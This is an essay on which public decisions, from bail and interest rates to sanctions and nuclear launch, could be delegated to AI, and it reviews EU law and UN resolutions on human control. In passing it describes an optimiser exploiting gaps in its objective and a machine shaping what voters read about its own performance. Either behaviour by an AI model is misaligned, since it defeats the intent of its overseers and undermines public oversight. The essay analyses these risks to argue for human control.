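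Leaving the choice of means to a machine becomes a problem when the means themselves do harm. Suppose ministers want sanctions that will cut a hostile state's arms spending by 30% with as little harm to civilians as possible. A machine finds two packages that would work.

| Package | Extra deaths | People pushed into poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fuel | 400 | 2,000,000 |
| Ban on fertiliser and farm machinery | 900 | 500,000 |

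The ministers' aim doesn't determine which package is less harmful. If one death counts as much as *k* people in poverty, the fuel ban does 400*k* + 2,000,000 units of harm and the farming ban does 900*k* + 500,000. The two are equal when *k* is 3,000. A machine can calculate that figure, but not whether the right value of *k* is higher or lower.

Suppose the ministers choose 5,000, which favours the fuel ban. The machine searches again and finds a package with 350 deaths and the same amount of poverty, but nearly all the deaths would occur in a region where an ethnic minority lives. By the ministers' formula, this is the best package. They add a rule against concentrating harm on one group. The next search finds a package that would probably kill nobody but has a 1% chance of causing a famine that kills 35,000 people. That is also 350 deaths on average, and the ministers never decided how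 much worse a small chance of famine is than a steady loss of life.

Each new rule fixes only the problem the ministers have just noticed. An objective function ranks options only by the features it was given. A program that searches thousands of packages will tend to find ones that score well on those features but do badly on something else. The ministers also can't write down all their preferences beforehand, because they form some of them only when they see a real option.

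Human officials also make value judgements when they fill gaps in their instructions. But an official who noticed that the deaths would fall on one minority would probably consult the ministers first. Engineers could build a machine that also referred the decision to ministers whenever its options differed in a way the formula didn't cover. This is the best version of the proposal, but two packages differ in countless ways, and deciding which differences matter morally is itself a value judgement. If the machine referred every difference to the ministers, they would soon stop reading the referrals.

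The division between ends and means works when there are few trade-offs and legislators can settle them in advance, as Congress did when it tied pensions to prices. It does not work for sanctions or most decisions in war.

### Only decisions that people can reverse

Another proposal would let machines make any decision that people can reverse. Mistakes would then do less harm, and voters could always change course. People would also not have to agree on what counts as an end.

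Few decisions are completely reversible, however. A court can free someone it jailed by mistake, but it can't give back the job she lost while in jail. How much harm builds up before somebody notices and corrects the fault matters more than whether the decision can be reversed. A faulty program that wrongly jailed ten people a day would jail 30 people if the court noticed and stopped it after three days, and 7,300 if the court took two years. The authorities could legally have reversed Australia's false welfare debts and Michigan's false fraud findings at any time, but they took years to do it.

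A rule based only on whether an action is reversible leaves out the harm that can come from doing nothing. The hardest counterexample is the gun that a warship's crew sets to fire automatically at incoming missiles. Nobody can take back a shot, and if the target turns out to be an airliner, everyone on board dies. But waiting for a person to decide could sink the ship, which is just as permanent.

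Governments could make an exception for emergencies that leave no time for a person to decide, but they would have to limit it to narrow defensive tasks like the gun's. Otherwise, a general who receives a warning of nuclear attack could also say there was no time.

### A right to a human decision

Some people think that anyone seriously affected by a decision has a right to have a person make it. One reason is that a person can consider facts missing from the data, such as a defendant's explanation that she missed her last court date because she was in hospital. This reason would weaken if machines became better at handling unusual cases. A second reason, which would hold even if machines improved, is that someone about to lose her freedom deserves a decision from a person who understands what that means and will take responsibility for it.

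The difficult case is a defendant whom a judge would jail but an algorithm would release. The New York simulations suggest there are many such defendants, and plenty of them would gladly have given up their right to a human decision.

A court could solve part of this problem by letting a machine release defendants but allowing only a judge to jail them, so that nobody would lose their freedom by a machine's decision. Some evidence from Dane County supports this rule, because the tool there mostly erred by being too harsh. However, a released defendant may attack someone, and the release then seriously affects the victim too. If potential victims also had a right to a human decision, every case would go back to a judge.

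The right is also hard to apply when a decision affects a whole country. A judge can listen to one defendant, but a central bank can't hear from everyone who might lose a job after an interest-rate rise, and nobody knows in advance who those people will be.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

Another view, close to Danaher's and Lazar's, is that a machine should be allowed to make decisions only if it can give reasons that citizens can examine and criticise.

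Suppose a model that has predicted landslides very accurately for years now predicts that an unstable slope above a village will collapse within an hour. Even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at this prediction, it would be absurd to keep the villagers in their homes until someone could.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the model's record is itself a reason citizens can assess. This is a good answer, but it changes the proposal considerably, because it makes an opaque system acceptable wherever the system has a long public record of success. Landslide warnings could meet that test and interest-rate decisions might one day, but wars are too rare for a system to build such a record.

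### Consent and good results

The most permissive proposal reserves no decision for people, as long as the public consents to delegation and the results are good. It respects the wishes of citizens who would rather not decide something themselves, accounts for the harm people suffer when human leaders decide badly, and lets the division of work change as machines improve.

Suppose 80% of a country's voters agree to put a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons, and 40 years of peace follow. The arrangement seems to meet both conditions, but 40 years without a launch is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. A machine with a 1% chance each year of launching by mistake would get through 40 years without a launch about two times out of three, since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67.

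Consent is also incomplete, because the other 20% of voters did not agree, and neither did the foreigners whom the weapons would kill. If the machine influenced what voters read about its performance, even the majority's agreement would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

### Four decisions compared

The table shows how each proposal would apply to a machine that decides without anyone's approval and performs at least as well in tests as the people who now do the job.

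| Proposal | Bail ruling | Quarterly interest-rate change | Sanctions that will harm civilians | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People set ends, machines find means | Yes, if a law fixes the acceptable risk | Yes, if legislators set the target and the weights | No, since nobody can rank every harm beforehand | No, for the same reason |
| Reversible decisions only | It may release but not jail | Yes | No | No |
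| Right to a human decision | It may release but not jail | Yes, since one small change singles out nobody | No | No |
| Reasons citizens can assess | Yes, with a published formula | Yes, with a published rule | Rarely, since much of the evidence is secret | No |
| Consent and good results | Yes, if trials go well | Yes, after a long good record | Yes, unless foreigners must also consent | No, since no record could be long enough |

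The proposals on bail differ over whether a defendant has a claim to the best available decision or to a decision made by a person. Letting the machine release defendants but not jail them partly satisfies both claims.

Every proposal allows a machine to change interest rates, which is odd because a rate change affects far more people than a bail ruling. One reason is that the case concerns a single small step. A machine that raised the rate by a quarter of a point at 12 meetings in a row would add three points, and each step would pass every test in the table. Legislators would therefore have to limit the total change as well as each step. The verdicts also depend on a published rule or a long record, and no AI model yet has such a record in monetary policy.

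Sanctions count as irreversible because, although a government can lift them in a day, a child who went hungry for two years may never fully recover. The main disagreement about sanctions is over whose consent matters. If only voters in the country imposing them must consent, a machine with good results could decide to impose them. The civilians who suffer don't consent when human ministers impose sanctions either, so the objection that they haven't consented is partly an objection to sanctions themselves. But a parliament can question a human minister about why she accepted civilian deaths, and can remove her.

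The proposals agree that people should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but there is a serious argument for automating retaliation. An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing a country's leaders in a surprise attack. If a machine would retaliate automatically, the attack would be pointless. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for this purpose, although published accounts usually describe officers in a bunker as making the final decision. To deal with the same problem without a machine, Britain has each prime minister write sealed orders for the commanders of its nuclear-armed submarines, who would open them if an attack had destroyed the government.

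### What European law covers

European law comes closest to recognising a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical example is a bank's website refusing a loan without any employee looking at the application.

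The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output without thinking. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend.

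A separate EU directive from 2016 covers criminal justice. It forbids solely automated decisions that have serious adverse effects on a person, unless a law allows them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. A European country could therefore automate some bail rulings if it passed such a law. France is stricter and bars courts from basing a judgement about someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates that person's personality.

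The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Its high-risk list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including welfare benefits and credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The last area includes systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case, and systems intended to influence how people vote. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, developers must design these systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them. In most of these areas, someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on a system's output will also be able to demand an explanation of the system's role. The Act mostly regulates such systems without prohibiting them, although its preamble states that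 a human must make the final decision in court.

The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. As a result, the Act's rules on human oversight do not cover decisions about war.

### Who controls policy that affects everyone?

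No binding law on AI seems to reserve monetary or foreign policy for people. The GDPR and the AI Act mainly protect people from automated decisions about them as individuals. For example, a bank that used an automated system to refuse someone a mortgage might have to give that person an explanation and a human review. These laws would not require a central bank to do either if it used such a system to raise interest rates, even if everyone's mortgage payments rose as a result. The central bank would not have processed anyone's personal data, and setting interest rates is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

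Older laws offer some indirect protection for human control. The EU's treaties give monetary policy to the European Central Bank, whose Governing Council votes on interest rates, and American law gives the same power to the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Legislators would have to change those laws before a machine could take over the votes. But the members could still legally approve whatever a model recommends at every meeting.

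Courts have treated sanctions similarly. In 2008, the Court of Justice annulled an EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had not had a proper chance to answer the case against him. A patient whose hospital runs out of medicine because of sanctions has no comparable right. The AI Act's national security exclusion might not cover a foreign ministry that used AI to design a package of sanctions, but the ministry would not need it, because sanctions policy is not on the Act's high-risk list.

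The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, comes closer to protecting the public's control over policy. It obliges its parties to seek to ensure that AI does not undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions. A citizen could argue that a parliament which let a model set taxes was breaching that duty. But the wording leaves governments wide discretion, and the treaty excludes national defence.

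### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have made more specific promises about nuclear weapons, but none is a treaty. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

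The promise covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. If software had done Petrov's job and passed the alarm on as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide. They would still have made the final decision, so the arrangement would have complied with the wording Biden and Xi agreed on.

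France and Britain make a broader promise of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This seems to cover Petrov's job of assessing warnings as well as the president's decision.

In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

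On the same day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI. The table gives the votes on both resolutions and a 2024 committee vote on an earlier military AI text. The figures come from the United Nations, including its *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and from the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

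| Text and stage | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The United States, Russia, France and Britain voted against the nuclear resolution, which demanded human control. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), every nuclear weapon state either opposed it or abstained. China, France, Britain and the United States declined to support it even though they had each endorsed human control themselves. One possible reason is that the resolution covers whole command and communication systems, where these states may want to use AI for tasks such as analysing warnings. They may also not want to publish their nuclear procedures.

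The United States has also become more hostile to discussing military AI at the UN. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against the committee's text on the subject. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against that year's text. The American delegation objected that it could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology, the Arms Control Association reports.

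That resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, where governments and campaign groups discussed military AI. It was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. When the Assembly's disarmament committee debated the subject in October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. The United States replied that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence" (PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*). India told the committee that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* reports. Resolution 80/23 had also put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026, but it is unclear from public reports whether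 states have voted on a new text.

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. About 100 countries supported regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The governments agreed only to discuss possible rules further within two years.
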